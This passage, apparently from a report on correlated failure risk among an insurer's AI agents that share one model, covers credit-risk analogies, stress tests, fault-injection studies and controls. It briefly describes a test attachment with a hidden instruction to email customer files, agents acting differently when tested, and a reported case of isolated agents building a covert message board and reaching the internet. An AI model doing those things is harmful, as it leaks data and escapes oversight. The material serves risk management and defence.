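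A common fault may also miss some of the agents. Suppose it occurs in 2% of months and affects each agent with a probability of one half. Each agent's own chance of a faulty day is still about 2%, and the correlation is 0.24, almost the same as for a fault that occurs in 0.5% of months and affects all 30 agents. The expected shortfall at 99% is about $2.9 million in both cases, but the average loss in the worst 0.1% of months is about $3.7 million for the partial fault and $4.8 million for the complete one.

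The number of agents affected by a fault in their shared model depends partly on how much of their work the model does. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents on one model. It warns that correlated errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". But those agents use ordinary software to calculate the portfolios, and it gives different answers for different methods whatever the model does. According to the paper, the danger lies mainly in the step where the agents judge each other's work. If the insurer's payment agents also used a fixed formula to calculate amounts, a lenient model could still approve a false claim, but it could not miscalculate the payment.

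The insurer's other ten agents, which run on Models B and C and have a combined exposure of $400,000, hardly affect the result. If they also have a 2% chance of a faulty day and fail independently of Model A, they add $8,000 to the average monthly loss and about the same to the expected shortfall. This would change if one fault could hit all three models.

### The one-factor model from credit risk

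Banks have a standard method for adding up risks that share a cause. In the *one-factor model*, each borrower has a hidden score, which stands for the value of its assets. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. The score is

√R × F + √(1 − R) × e,

where F is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. R is the correlation between two borrowers' scores, and the bank sets the threshold to match each borrower's average chance p of default.

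Once F is known, the remaining luck is independent from borrower to borrower. With a very large number of small loans it cancels out, and the share of borrowers who default is simply the chance of default for that value of F:

N[(G(p) − √R × F) ÷ √(1 − R)].

N gives the probability that a normal variable falls below a given value, and G is its inverse. Bank rules use a value of F bad enough that it should occur only once in a thousand years. For a large company with a 2% yearly chance of default, the rules set R at about 16%, and the formula gives a chance of default of about 19% in such a year.

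The insurer can't put its failure correlation of 0.49 into this formula, because R is a correlation between hidden scores. At a 2% failure rate, an R of 0.49 would mean a failure correlation of only about 0.15. Matching the insurer's 0.49 takes an R of about 0.86. The expected shortfall at 99% is then roughly $4 million, against $4.8 million for the all-or-nothing fault, because in this model only half the agents fail in some bad months. The all-or-nothing version fits a bad update that reaches every agent, but the one-factor model may be a better fit for a gradual decline in answer quality.

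The bank formula also assumes that separate failures cancel completely, which doesn't hold for the insurer because six agents carry most of the exposure. With R at zero, the formula would give a loss of $96,000 in every month, but the insurer's expected shortfall in that case is $0.9 million.

The Basel Committee also wanted the capital for each loan to depend only on that loan. Taking the whole portfolio into account would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors, so the Committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks. The insurer, however, needs the measured risk of each agent to depend on the other agents as well. Under the 1% common fault, one more payment agent on Model A adds $500,000 to the expected shortfall, and the calculation should show this.

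Banks also have better data, because supervisors have recorded defaults for many years, while no comparable record exists for agents. The Committee used those default records to set its correlations for companies, which range from 12% to 24% before an adjustment for small firms.

### A floor that more agents do not lower

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result for a common fault that either strikes or doesn't. Suppose it strikes with probability c and costs M per agent, and each agent also has separate losses that average μ. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent at confidence level t approaches

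M × c ÷ (1 − t) + μ,

provided that c is no larger than 1 − t. The separate losses average out to μ. What remains is either M or nothing, and the worst cases include every month with a common fault. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding agents cannot push the figure below this floor.

With M set at 1, c at 3%, μ at 0.15 and the confidence level at 95%, the floor is 0.75, while the expected loss is only 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

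The same effect appears if the insurer divides its work among 300 agents, each with a tenth of the original exposure per agent. The expected shortfall falls from $0.9 million to about $0.3 million if failures are independent, but stays at $4.8 million with the 1% common fault.

Using different models can also leave a floor below which the variance won't fall. In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, the part of a single model's behaviour that the price gap did not explain had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over similar models would leave at least 0.010, or about half, however many were used. The researchers checked this by drawing groups of two to eight from the seven models, and the results closely followed the predicted curve.

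Nagaraj and Lee also simulated 256 agents and calculated how much money a firm would need per agent to cover losses at the 99% level. They left out irreversible losses.

| | Per agent | Total for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $59 | $15,000 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | $39,000 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 | $200,000 |
| One agent on its own | $2,245 | $575,000 if simply multiplied by 256 |

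The shared model makes the requirement about five times as high as it would be for independent agents. Pooling still removes about two thirds of the amount above the expected loss. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the requirement was $782 per agent, compared with $2,245 if pooling earned no credit. These figures don't support their conclusion that agents on a shared model earn "zero diversification credit" and that a firm should add up the agents' separate requirements.

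This is probably because the simulated agents' failures were only weakly correlated. Nagaraj and Lee describe the failure correlation as close to one, but they set the correlation between hidden scores at 0.55, with an attack in 3% of sessions. These values give a correlation of only about 0.2 between attacks on two agents.

The claim holds for the insurer when a common fault hits all 30 agents in 1% of months. Each agent's expected shortfall then equals its full exposure, the exposures add up to $4.8 million, and the combined expected shortfall is also $4.8 million. If the fault hits in only 0.4% of months, the combined figure is $2.5 million, a credit of nearly half. A firm's credit therefore has to be calculated, and the theorem shows only that adding more agents will not remove the rest of the risk.

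A firm would not see any of this from limits on single agents. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the score correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, the total risk changed, but no session breached a limit because each was as risky as before.

### The rate that nobody has measured

The main objection to these calculations is that the answer depends mostly on the common-fault rate, which the insurer doesn't know. Nagaraj and Lee accept this objection to their own work. The rate is the hardest number to estimate because a firm may have had only one common fault, or none.

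A record without faults is weak evidence that faults are rare. If a fault has probability p each month, the chance of n months without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. So n fault-free months show with 95% confidence only that the monthly probability is below about 3 ÷ n. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far, provided they have more than 30 cases.

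The insurer would need about 300 fault-free months, or 25 years, to show that its common-fault rate is below 1% a month. Three fault-free years show only that the rate is below about 8% a month. Even 25 years of data would not establish the current system's rate, because the provider would have replaced the model many times and the early data would come from a different system.

The insurer also can't estimate the fault rate much faster by pooling the firm's record with those of 24 other firms on Model A. A fault in the model could affect all 25 firms at once, so a year of their combined records is much closer to 12 months of evidence than to 300. Records from 25 different models would provide more evidence, but only if those models had similar fault rates and did not fail together.

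A record with no common faults can also lead the insurer to underestimate its average loss. If the true common-fault rate is 1% a month, the insurer has a 70% chance of seeing no common fault in three years. During those years each agent fails in about 1% of months, so the insurer would probably estimate its average loss at about $48,000 a month, half the true figure. The insurer can ignore common faults when calculating the average only if it already knows each agent's true failure rate.

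### Calculating with a range

Using the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious estimate can make a risk look smaller than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The upper limit for the rate of false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate of that rate, based on experts' knowledge of the test as well as the results, was lower and gave a 5.3% chance.

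The insurer could make a similar mistake when a single agent fails. If a common fault and a separate one each have a 1% chance, there is about an even chance that the model is to blame. If staff used the 8% limit for the common fault instead, they would put that chance at about 90% and might overlook an attack on that one agent. In drug safety, where regulators prescribe the rule, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make side effects nobody has seen appear more common than they are.

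Winkler and colleagues recommend starting with an estimate based on everything known about the event, then updating it with the record. Suppose the insurer uses published incidents and its staff's judgement to set a starting estimate equivalent to one common fault in 100 months. After 36 fault-free months, the estimate becomes one in 136, or 0.74%, and the expected shortfall is about $3.8 million. If the starting estimate were equivalent to half a fault in 50 months, which is also 1%, the results would be 0.58% and about $3.2 million. Because the starting estimate affects the result, the insurer should write it down where others can dispute it.

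Nagaraj and Lee recommend using assumed rates with a sensitivity analysis rather than a single estimate. The insurer would therefore show its committee the whole table, which runs from $1.3 million if a common fault occurs once in 83 years to $4.8 million if one occurs every eight years. The committee can then check which of its decisions would change within that range, and it may find that few would.

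For some decisions, the committee only needs to know how often faults must occur for a safeguard to be worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a month and would completely prevent common faults that cost $4.8 million each. It saves money on average if such faults occur in more than 0.21% of months, or about once in 40 years. The committee can't know the true rate, but it may well be able to agree on whether a fault in Model A is likely to affect all 30 agents more often than that.

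## Stress testing all the agents at once

The insurer may never learn how often a common fault will strike Model A, but it can find out what one would cost. A *stress test* assumes that a stated fault has happened and measures the result, so nobody has to agree on a probability first. The steps are the same for any fault:

1. Choose a fault in something the agents share.
2. Fix its size and duration.
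3. Apply it to every agent that the dependency map links to it.
4. Record which agents, safeguards and staff procedures fail.
5. Add up the losses from the start of the fault until the work is back to normal.
6. Compare the total with what the firm can bear.

The firm should choose the size of the fault before it calculates any losses, because a team that has seen an alarming total can easily find reasons to assume a milder fault.

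The last step needs figures that a firm may not have ready. Suppose the insurer's finance director works out that the firm could lose $10 million in one event before it had to raise new capital, and that customers would tolerate at most five working days of disrupted claims.

### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Size and duration | Agents affected | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes Model A too ready to approve requests | Half of payments go to the wrong accounts until someone stops the agents | 30 | Hours until someone notices, hours until each group stops, dollars lost |
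| A malicious document arrives with the claims | 20 copies in one day, with varied wording | Up to 24 that read outside text | Agents that obey it, records that leave the firm, minutes until an alarm |
| The cloud region for Models A and B goes down | Two working days | 36 | Items left undone, days until the backlog clears, payments sent unchecked |
| The provider withdraws Model A | Five working days' notice | 30 | Agents ready by the deadline, days of work done by hand |

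For the malicious document, the insurer can write a claim attachment with a hidden instruction to email a customer's file to an outside address. The file is a fake with a unique marker and the address belongs to the insurer, so the insurer only has to count the copies that arrive. Six of the 24 agents run on Model B, so the test also shows whether wording that works on one model works on the other.

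In the outage, the 12 coding agents' work can wait, but the other 24 agents normally handle 2,400 items a day. Ten spare staff who need five minutes per item can do 960 a day, which leaves 2,880 undone after two days. If the agents can work 20% faster afterwards, they clear an extra 480 items a day and need six more days to catch up. Claims are therefore late for eight working days, three more than customers would tolerate.

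When the provider withdraws the model, the amount of payment work that staff must do by hand depends on which agents the insurer tests first on a replacement. If its two testers start with the payment agents, those agents can be ready by day nine. Staff then have to cover 10 *agent-days* of payment work, where one agent-day is one day of one agent's work. If the testers leave the payment agents until last, staff have to cover 222 agent-days.

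Work by supervisors and industry is useful for the insurer's outage and document scenarios. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, which began in April 2026, tests a disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. When a committee of British MPs called for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. An industry taskforce had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. The insurer will probably have to write the first scenario itself, because in that one the model keeps running but gives worse answers.

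### The faulty update, hour by hour

A faulty day on Model A costs the insurer $4.8 million. If the agents do their work evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., that is $600,000 an hour, of which payments account for $375,000, coding for $150,000 and customer service for $75,000.

| Time | What happens | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The update reaches all 30 agents | None |
| 11:00 | A supervisor sees agents promising refunds that the policy rules out | $1.2 million |
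| 13:00 | The customer service and payment teams compare notes and suspect the model | $2.4 million |
| 14:00 | The head of claims payments stops the payment agents | $3.0 million |
| 15:00 | The customer service agents stop | $3.2 million |
| 16:00 | The coding agents stop | $3.4 million |

The payment checker also runs on Model A, so it never raises an alarm. The first warning comes from the group of agents that loses the least money per hour, because customers reply to them.

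If D is the number of hours until someone notices, and P, C and K are the further hours until the payment, customer service and coding agents stop, the loss is

$600,000 × D + $375,000 × P + $75,000 × C + $150,000 × K.

An hour's delay in noticing costs the most because every agent is still running. After that the order of stopping matters. If the insurer had stopped the coding agents at 14:00 and the payment agents at 16:00, it would have lost $450,000 more. And if the supervisor had been able to stop the payment agents at 11:00 on suspicion alone, the total would have been about $2.3 million. (Flawed code goes on doing damage after the agent that wrote it has stopped, so K should really run until someone removes the code.)

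The scenario assumes an obvious fault that people would notice within hours. Suppose the update were only a tenth as strong, so that 5% of payments went astray and the insurer lost $60,000 an hour. If nobody noticed for 20 working days, the loss would be $9.8 million, nearly three times the loss from the stronger fault. The insurer should therefore run each scenario at several strengths, with a detection time to suit each.

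### Starting from an intolerable loss

In a *reverse stress test*, a firm starts from a loss it could not bear and works out what would cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would take three percentage points off their main capital ratio. The crises varied widely. Eighty-six banks named cyberattacks as an operational disruption that would come with their crisis, and 44 named the loss of services from outside suppliers.

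The insurer can put $10 million into the formula and solve for D. With the stopping times above, the strong fault costs $10 million if nobody notices it for 13 working hours, or until early afternoon on the second day. If staff also failed to recover any of the misdirected payments, the time would drop to about seven hours. The weak fault takes 163 working hours, or just over four weeks, to reach the same loss.

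Nobody can say how likely such an update is, but the insurer can investigate whether anyone would notice it in time. For the weak fault, the evidence is encouraging. Staff check 300 outputs from the six payment agents each week and normally find about six errors, but with the fault they would find about 21. Noticing the fault after one week instead of four would cut the loss from $9.8 million to $2.6 million, provided the people checking don't rely on Model A to determine what a correct payment looks like.

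A reverse test can also fail to find anything. Some banks needed implausibly large shocks, and ECB Banking Supervision offers two possible explanations: the bank carries little risk, or its models don't respond enough to the scenario. An insurer whose staff can't think of any way to lose $10 million should suspect the second explanation, because $4.8 million a day depends on one model.

### Four ways to run a test

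So far the insurer has only calculated with assumed times and error rates. It can measure these instead, but no single method measures all of them.

| Method | What the firm does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Managers talk through the fault as a referee feeds them news | Who would decide, and which teams assume that another team will act | Whether the agents really fail, or really stop |
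| Replay | Runs past cases through an altered model | How many more decisions go wrong, and what they cost | Attacks that have not happened yet, and how customers would respond |
| Planted faults | Breaks tools, messages or model answers in a test copy | Which agents and safeguards catch the fault | How often the fault occurs in real life |
| Live drill | Stops real agents, or switches them to another model | Actual stopping and switching times | The response to wrong answers, which would be unsafe to cause on purpose |

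Desk exercises are inexpensive and quickly find basic gaps, such as a stop button that only one person may press, with no cover when that person is away. But the participants supply the technical facts themselves, so an exercise won't expose a mistaken belief they all share, such as that the agents stop within a minute.

For a replay, the insurer could rerun 1,000 settled claims with an added instruction telling the model to believe whatever claimants say, then compare the new decisions with the correct ones. This gives an error rate in dollars for work the firm really does. However, an added instruction only roughly imitates a bad update, and it may be easier to spot in the results. Also, if the altered agent asks a repair shop a question that the original agent never asked, the records won't contain the shop's answer.

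Live drills are the only way to measure P, C and K properly. Timing should continue until the last action takes effect, because a payment agent may have already sent the bank 50 transfers that will go through after the agent stops.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and combining several kinds of evidence. The insurer might start with a desk exercise, move on to replay and planted faults, and then run a live drill on two reporting agents before any test involves payments.

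### What planted faults have shown

Engineers call planting faults on purpose *fault injection*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents and traces a related practice, deliberately breaking parts of a live service, to Netflix. Planting faults is useful because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in live use. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains this for faults in the messages between agents.

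Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and introduces faults into some of the tools' responses. To get a realistic mix of faults, they used a language model to sort 57,240 discussions from open-source projects that connect agents to tools. About 70% of the failures the model found were plain error messages. The rest were wrong or malformed data, delays, and tools that never responded.

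They then ran agents on 25 tasks, for 1,350 runs in all, and switched on faults in a third of the runs. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 88% to 97% of the faulty runs still finished, depending on the set-up, compared with 95% to 100% of those without faults. A dashboard that counted finished tasks would therefore have shown only a small drop.

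The larger of the two models they tested coped no better than the smaller one. Both were open-weight models well behind today's best, so the insurer can infer little from this about Model A. The mix of faults was also harsh. Over 90% were permanent, probably because people tend to report problems that don't go away. The 60% measures the damage once such faults are present, so a firm can't use it as a forecast.

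In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, the agent never encountered a fault, sometimes because it answered without using a tool. Without those runs, the score falls by 67% rather than 60%. The insurer should check that a planted fault reached the agent before counting the run as a pass.

Bad data seems to be harder for agents than broken tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups with twelve kinds of fault. On average, the agents passed 9.2 of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but about 4.8 of 10 when it returned poor data. This is plausible, since a false figure comes without an error message to alert the agent. The insurer would therefore need to test its agents with wrong entries planted in the claims database, as well as with the database switched off.

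The two studies leave it unclear whether better software around the model would help. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents built with different software handled faults differently, and suggest that error handling matters more than the size of the model. But *AgentCheck* ran one Gemini model in two ways, and both versions passed 96 of 120 tests.

Even a clear failure can be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in simulated airline and shop systems. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it had not. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has changed may have seen the unchanged booking and ignored it, or may never have checked. In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used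 the information in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27.

The distinction affects what the insurer should fix. If the payment agent relies on a false "policy in force" entry without opening the policy, a rule requiring it to open the policy may be enough. That rule won't help if the agent has read the lapsed policy and pays anyway.

A firm can test its investigators with the same faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) records how five agent systems behaved when faults were planted in their model calls, tools, safeguards and messages, then removes the labels and tests whether a diagnostic method can name and locate each fault. The insurer could give such records to its on-call staff and time how long they take to do the same. It helps to record each case with and without the fault, as the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems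 in Software Engineering* (2026) does, although its users still have to compare the two records by hand.

### Setting exposure against the safeguards that still work

To capture wrong-way risk in a stress test, Nagaraj and Lee put the harm and the safeguards into one index, adapted from a measure of whether a bank could pay everyone who might ask for their money back. For one agent and one type of reversible harm it is

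mismatch = a × reach − w × safeguards.

Here "safeguards" is the amount of harm the controls around the agent could prevent or reverse in time. The weight a is how much of the agent's reach the situation activates, and w is the fraction of the safeguards that still works. A positive result means some of the harm gets through.

In their example, reach is 1 and the safeguards can handle 1.5. In normal conditions a is 0.3 and w is 1, so the mismatch is (0.3 × 1) − (1 × 1.5) = −1.2. Under stress a rises to 2.2 and w falls to 0.4, so the mismatch becomes (2.2 × 1) − (0.4 × 1.5) = +1.6. (A weight above 1 makes sense if the stress activates unused permissions.) Stress has turned a comfortable margin into a shortfall without any change to the agent or its controls.

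The insurer's six payment agents can together send or approve $12 million a day. Suppose the checking agent can normally stop $6 million of wrong payments a day and staff can stop or recover another $3 million. On an ordinary day about 1% of payments go wrong, so the mismatch is $0.12 million − $9 million, or about −$8.9 million. After the faulty update, half the payments go wrong and the checking agent stops none of them. The mismatch becomes $6 million − $3 million, or +$3 million, which is the loss for payments in the register.

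The index is only as accurate as its weights, and Nagaraj and Lee chose theirs for illustration. The insurer can use tests to estimate its own. If it plants 50 wrong payments in a test copy with the fault switched on, the share that the safeguards catch is an estimate of w.

Nagaraj and Lee sum the index over all agents for each type of harm, so one agent's spare safeguards can cancel another's shortfall. If the coding agents had a mismatch of −$4 million, the two groups together would show −$1 million and look safe. But being able to undo a bad program doesn't help recover a wrong payment. Unless the agents share their safeguards, the insurer should add up only the positive figures.

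Nagaraj and Lee also propose checking the total against a second estimate, which the firm makes from a few factors it can observe across all its agents, such as how many share a model, how many steps they take between human checks, and how long ago anyone validated them. If this firm-wide estimate moves closely with the agent-by-agent total, the chosen factors explain the risk. In a simulation where the factors did explain the risk, the firm-wide estimate accounted for 95% of the variation in the total, compared with only 53% after a hidden source of risk was added.

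A large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to look for an unlisted dependency or a route for spread. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the simulation, the gap appeared because the agent-by-agent total included the hidden source. If the insurer doesn't know that the vendor's handwriting tool runs on Model A, it may leave the tool out of both estimates, and they will agree.

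The firm-wide estimate is also hard to fit, because it requires many incidents and the insurer has had few. A cruder version, which needs only the insurer's accounts, compares the total losses that the agents' owners reported last year with the refunds, write-offs and overtime that the finance department recorded. If the owners reported $0.9 million and finance recorded $1.4 million, the insurer should find out what caused the $0.5 million difference.

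### How a test can mislead

The easiest mistake is to leave a safeguard working when the fault would have disabled it. If the insurer replays old claims with an altered payment agent but leaves the checking agent on the normal version of Model A, the checker will catch many of the errors and the risk will look lower than it is. The insurer has to alter every agent on Model A, including those it counts as controls.

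Agents may also behave differently in a test. A test copy tends to contain invented names, round sums and a bank that accepts every transfer, and a model that picks up on these signs may be more or less careful than it is in real work. Using real past cases removes some of the signs. The insurer can also have staff check similar decisions from the test copy and from live work. If 1% are wrong in the test and 3% are wrong in live work, the test understates the agents' error rate. Staff would need to check about 800 decisions from each to detect that difference reliably, and the comparison would still only cover how the agents behave without a fault.

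Staff also change their behaviour when they know about a drill. They will be watching the screens that day, so an announced drill gives good stopping times but can't give a reliable detection time, D. To measure D, the insurer could slip a few wrong payments to its own accounts into the normal work without telling the reviewers, and time how long it takes someone to ask about them.

A small test also won't show what happens when there is more work than staff can handle. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. In the hourly scenario, the payment agents make 375 payments before they stop, and about 188 go to the wrong accounts. If each recall takes half an hour, ten people need more than nine hours to attempt them all, and by then the money may have moved on. In a test with ten planted payments, the same ten people would recover all of them in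 half an hour. If staff recovered nothing in the real event, the loss would rise from $3.4 million to about $5.3 million.

Testing a few agents at a time can also miss a shortage of fallback capacity. Suppose the insurer's contract for Model B allows enough requests for 1,200 items a day, and the document-review agents already use half of that. A drill that moves two customer service agents to Model B adds 200 items and goes smoothly. In a real failure of Model A, all 12 customer service agents would move and add 1,200 items. Model B's provider would then refuse a third of the combined work, including some document reviews unrelated to the fault.

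A drill with all 12 agents would reveal the limit in the contract, but it would still make the fallback look better than it would be in a real failure. If Model A failed, many of its other customers would also be switching to Model B, which they won't be doing during the insurer's drill. ECB Banking Supervision found a similar problem in the banks' rescue plans, some of which were too optimistic because many banks would be trying the same thing at once. For example, 40% planned to sell portfolios or other assets, which is harder when other banks are selling too.

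## Reducing the exposure and setting limits

The insurer now knows from its stress tests roughly what a fault in Model A would cost, and it can work out how much each remedy would save. Some remedies lower the $4.8 million that the 30 agents lose on a faulty day, while others lower the chance of a common fault, which the insurer still assumes to be 1% a month. A few do neither but are useful for another reason.

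### Lower permissions

The payment agents account for $3.0 million of the $4.8 million, so they are the place to start. Each can send $2 million a day, and the insurer assumes that a fault misdirects half of that and that staff recover half of the misdirected money. If the insurer cuts the daily limit to $400,000, the same assumptions give an exposure of $100,000 per agent, and the Model A total falls to $2.4 million. The worst 1% of months are still the ones with a common fault, so the expected shortfall at 99% also falls to $2.4 million.

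The six agents handle about 600 claim payments a day, worth $12 million. Under the new limit they can send only $2.4 million of that, and staff have to release the rest. If the payments were all the same size, staff would release 480 of them, which at five minutes each is a day's work for five people. But claims vary a lot in size. If the largest tenth of payments makes up 80% of the money, the agents can send the other 540 and staff release 60, which takes five hours.

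The saving depends on staff catching the wrong payments among those 60. Staff should look at each claim before they see the agent's recommendation because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the recommendation first is no longer an independent check.

### Checks that use no model

Ordinary software can compare the account receiving a payment with the one on the customer's policy, and block the payment if they differ. If this rule caught 80% of misdirected payments, the payment agents' loss would fall from $3.0 million to $0.6 million, the same as with the lower limit. Staff would have to step in only when a customer changed banks. But the rule would not stop a false claim from being paid to the right account, or a payment to a wrong account already on file.

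A rule can also be better than a checking agent that catches just as many errors on average. Ghanem writes b for the chance that the first agent gets a given case wrong and t for the chance that the checker misses the error. Both vary from case to case, and the share of cases on which an error gets through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the claims that are hard for the payment agent are also hard for the checking agent. Suppose that on the easiest 90% of claims, the payment agent is wrong 1% of the time and the checking agent misses 5% of errors. On the other 10%, the figures are 20% and 60%. Multiplying the averages, 2.9% and 10.5%, suggests that errors get through on 0.3% of claims. The true figure is 1.2%, and nearly all of those claims are hard ones. A rule that missed 10.5% of errors on easy and hard claims alike would let errors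 through on only 0.3% of claims.

The example doesn't assume that the two agents share a model. It needs only that they find the same claims hard.

### Changing a few agents at a time

The insurer can fix the model version so that it decides when its agents change, and use a staged rollout to try each new version on a few agents first. Suppose half of Model A's common faults arrive with updates, and a trial catches 80% of those. The common-fault rate then falls from 1% to 0.6% a month, and the expected shortfall to about $3.2 million. The other half of the faults come from serving errors, attacks and learned dispositions, and trials of new versions prevent few of these.

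A small trial catches only faults that raise the error rate a lot. If the insurer tries an update on one agent from each group and staff check 50 outputs per agent, they normally find three errors in total in a week. A fault that adds five percentage points to the error rate would raise that to ten or eleven, which is hard to miss, but one that adds 0.8 points would raise it only to about four, which could easily be chance.

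The trial agents also need to be tested on unusual cases, or the trial may miss faults like the one at Google in 2025, where faulty code passed through a gradual rollout without ever running. A longer trial also keeps the other agents on an old version with known weaknesses for longer.

### Separate groups of agents

Dividing the agents into groups that can't read each other's work limits how far a fault can spread. If a fault passes along 30% of the links between agents, having each coding agent read programs from two others instead of five lowers the branching ratio from 1.5 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an outbreak. The drawback is that agents can no longer borrow some useful code.

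The expected shortfall from a common fault stays at $4.8 million. Nagaraj and Lee also say that segmentation slows contagion but does not stop a fault in the shared model from reaching every group.

The separation also has to cover any services the agents share. The OpenAI agents with the unauthorised message board were supposed to be isolated from each other, but in July 2026 they made the board by writing files to an internal service for software packages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. They also reached the internet through that service. The insurer's coding agents are still connected if they all install packages from one store.

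### Whether to use a second model

Suppose the insurer moves its six payment agents to Model B, which has its own common fault in 1% of months, independent of Model A's. A fault in Model A now costs $1.8 million and a fault in Model B costs $3.0 million. Both strike in the same month only once in 10,000 months, so the expected shortfall at 99% for the 30 agents falls from $4.8 million to about $3.0 million. (The document-review agents already on Model B would fail too, which makes it $3.3 million.)

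But the chance that a common fault hits some of the 30 agents rises from 1% to 1.99% a month, and the average loss stays at $96,000. In the worst 2% of months, the move helps much less, cutting the average loss from about $2.7 million to $2.4 million.

If some faults hit both models, the gain shrinks. Let s be the share of each model's common faults that the other model has at the same time. The expected shortfall is then about

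$3.0 million + s × $1.8 million.

| Share of common faults that hit both models | Expected shortfall at 99% | Monthly chance of any common fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 million | 2.0% |
| 25% | $3.5 million | 1.75% |
| 50% | $3.9 million | 1.5% |
| All | $4.8 million | 1.0% |

If s were between 0.38 and 0.65, the range of correlations between different models' arithmetic errors, the expected shortfall would be $3.7 million to $4.2 million. Nobody has shown that faults in real work have similar correlations.

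People who favour several models often do so for another reason, which is to avoid depending on one supplier. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece by an entrepreneur who works with companies adopting AI, warns against "choke points", where one supplier decides what a customer pays and what it can use. Messer compares them to Oracle's database language. Companies wrote decades of business logic in it and had to rewrite all that code to leave Oracle. Instructions tuned to one model could make it similarly hard for a firm to switch.

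That is a good argument for being able to leave a provider, but a weaker one for expecting fewer wrong answers. A second model does help when a provider has an outage or withdraws its model. According to a chart in the article, 81% of companies run three or more model families, up from 68%. The insurer would be counted in that 81% even though 92% of its exposure is on one model.

Studies of correlated errors are the main evidence that changing vendors may achieve little, and Ghanem explains why. Two AI systems can share training data, an ancestor model, training methods, surrounding software, a way of checking, and the specification they check against. Changing vendors addresses the shared training methods and part of the shared ancestry. The training data typically still overlap, and the systems also share any templates and tools the insurer keeps.

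Keeping agents ready to run on either of two models also takes more testing. If each model changes four times a year and testing an agent takes three days, testing 30 agents on one model takes 360 working days a year. Testing all 30 on both models takes 720, and the insurer's two testers have about 440 between them. Staff also have to learn how both models behave. If Model B suited the payment agents less well and a common fault hit them in 1.5% of months, the average loss would rise by $15,000 a month, while the expected shortfall would barely change.

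A cheaper option is to move only the agent that checks payments, which would require a sixth of the testing needed to move all six. If that agent stopped 60% of the other five agents' wrong payments on a faulty day, a fault in Model A would cost about $2.8 million, slightly less than if all six were moved. The insurer would have to measure the 60% figure on the payment agents' own mistakes, since the whole benefit depends on that figure.

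### Harm that nobody can undo

The conclusion that only prevention works against irreversible harm comes from a proof by Nagaraj and Lee, which depends on one important assumption.

Their proof uses three kinds of control. *Review* detects harmful actions, *reversal* undoes them, and *prevention* makes them impossible for the agent. With enough review and reversal, recoverable losses can fall towards zero, but the irreversible ones stay as they were. If an irreversible event has a probability p each month and costs at least θ, the average loss in the worst 1% of months is at least

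θ × p ÷ 0.01,

or θ itself once p reaches 1%. If this is more than the firm will accept, no amount of review or reversal is enough.

In the paper's example, irreversible events cost at least $50,000 and occur in about 0.59% of sessions. The formula gives roughly $29,700, compared with an acceptable figure of $2,500. The cheapest set of controls that met all the limits prevented 99% of the irreversible actions, even though prevention cost four times as much per unit as review.

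Review can partly replace prevention if it can block an action before it takes effect. Suppose an insurer has a 0.5% chance each month of losing $800,000 in an irreversible transfer. Losses from this cause then average $400,000 in the worst 1% of months, but the board will accept only $200,000. A reviewer who sees each transfer before it leaves and blocks half of the bad ones would bring the average down to that limit.

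If review blocks a share q of the events, the bound shrinks to 1 − q times its former size. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and say their result depends on how a system's controls are arranged. This reduction requires the events to be rare. If they happened in 2% of months, blocking half would leave them in 1% of months, so every month in the worst 1% could still contain one.

So the theorem rules out relying on alerts that arrive after the money has gone, but it allows a human approver. A reviewing agent on Model A can't replace the human, because its q could fall to zero on a faulty day.

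The practical changes for the insurer are fairly small. It can hold the first payment to any new account for a day, which delays the payment but leaves time to cancel it before it becomes irreversible. It can also remove email access from the document-review agents, whose work doesn't require writing to anyone outside the firm. Removing an ability still works when a more capable model arrives, whereas detection has to improve to keep up with the model.

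### A stop with a measured time

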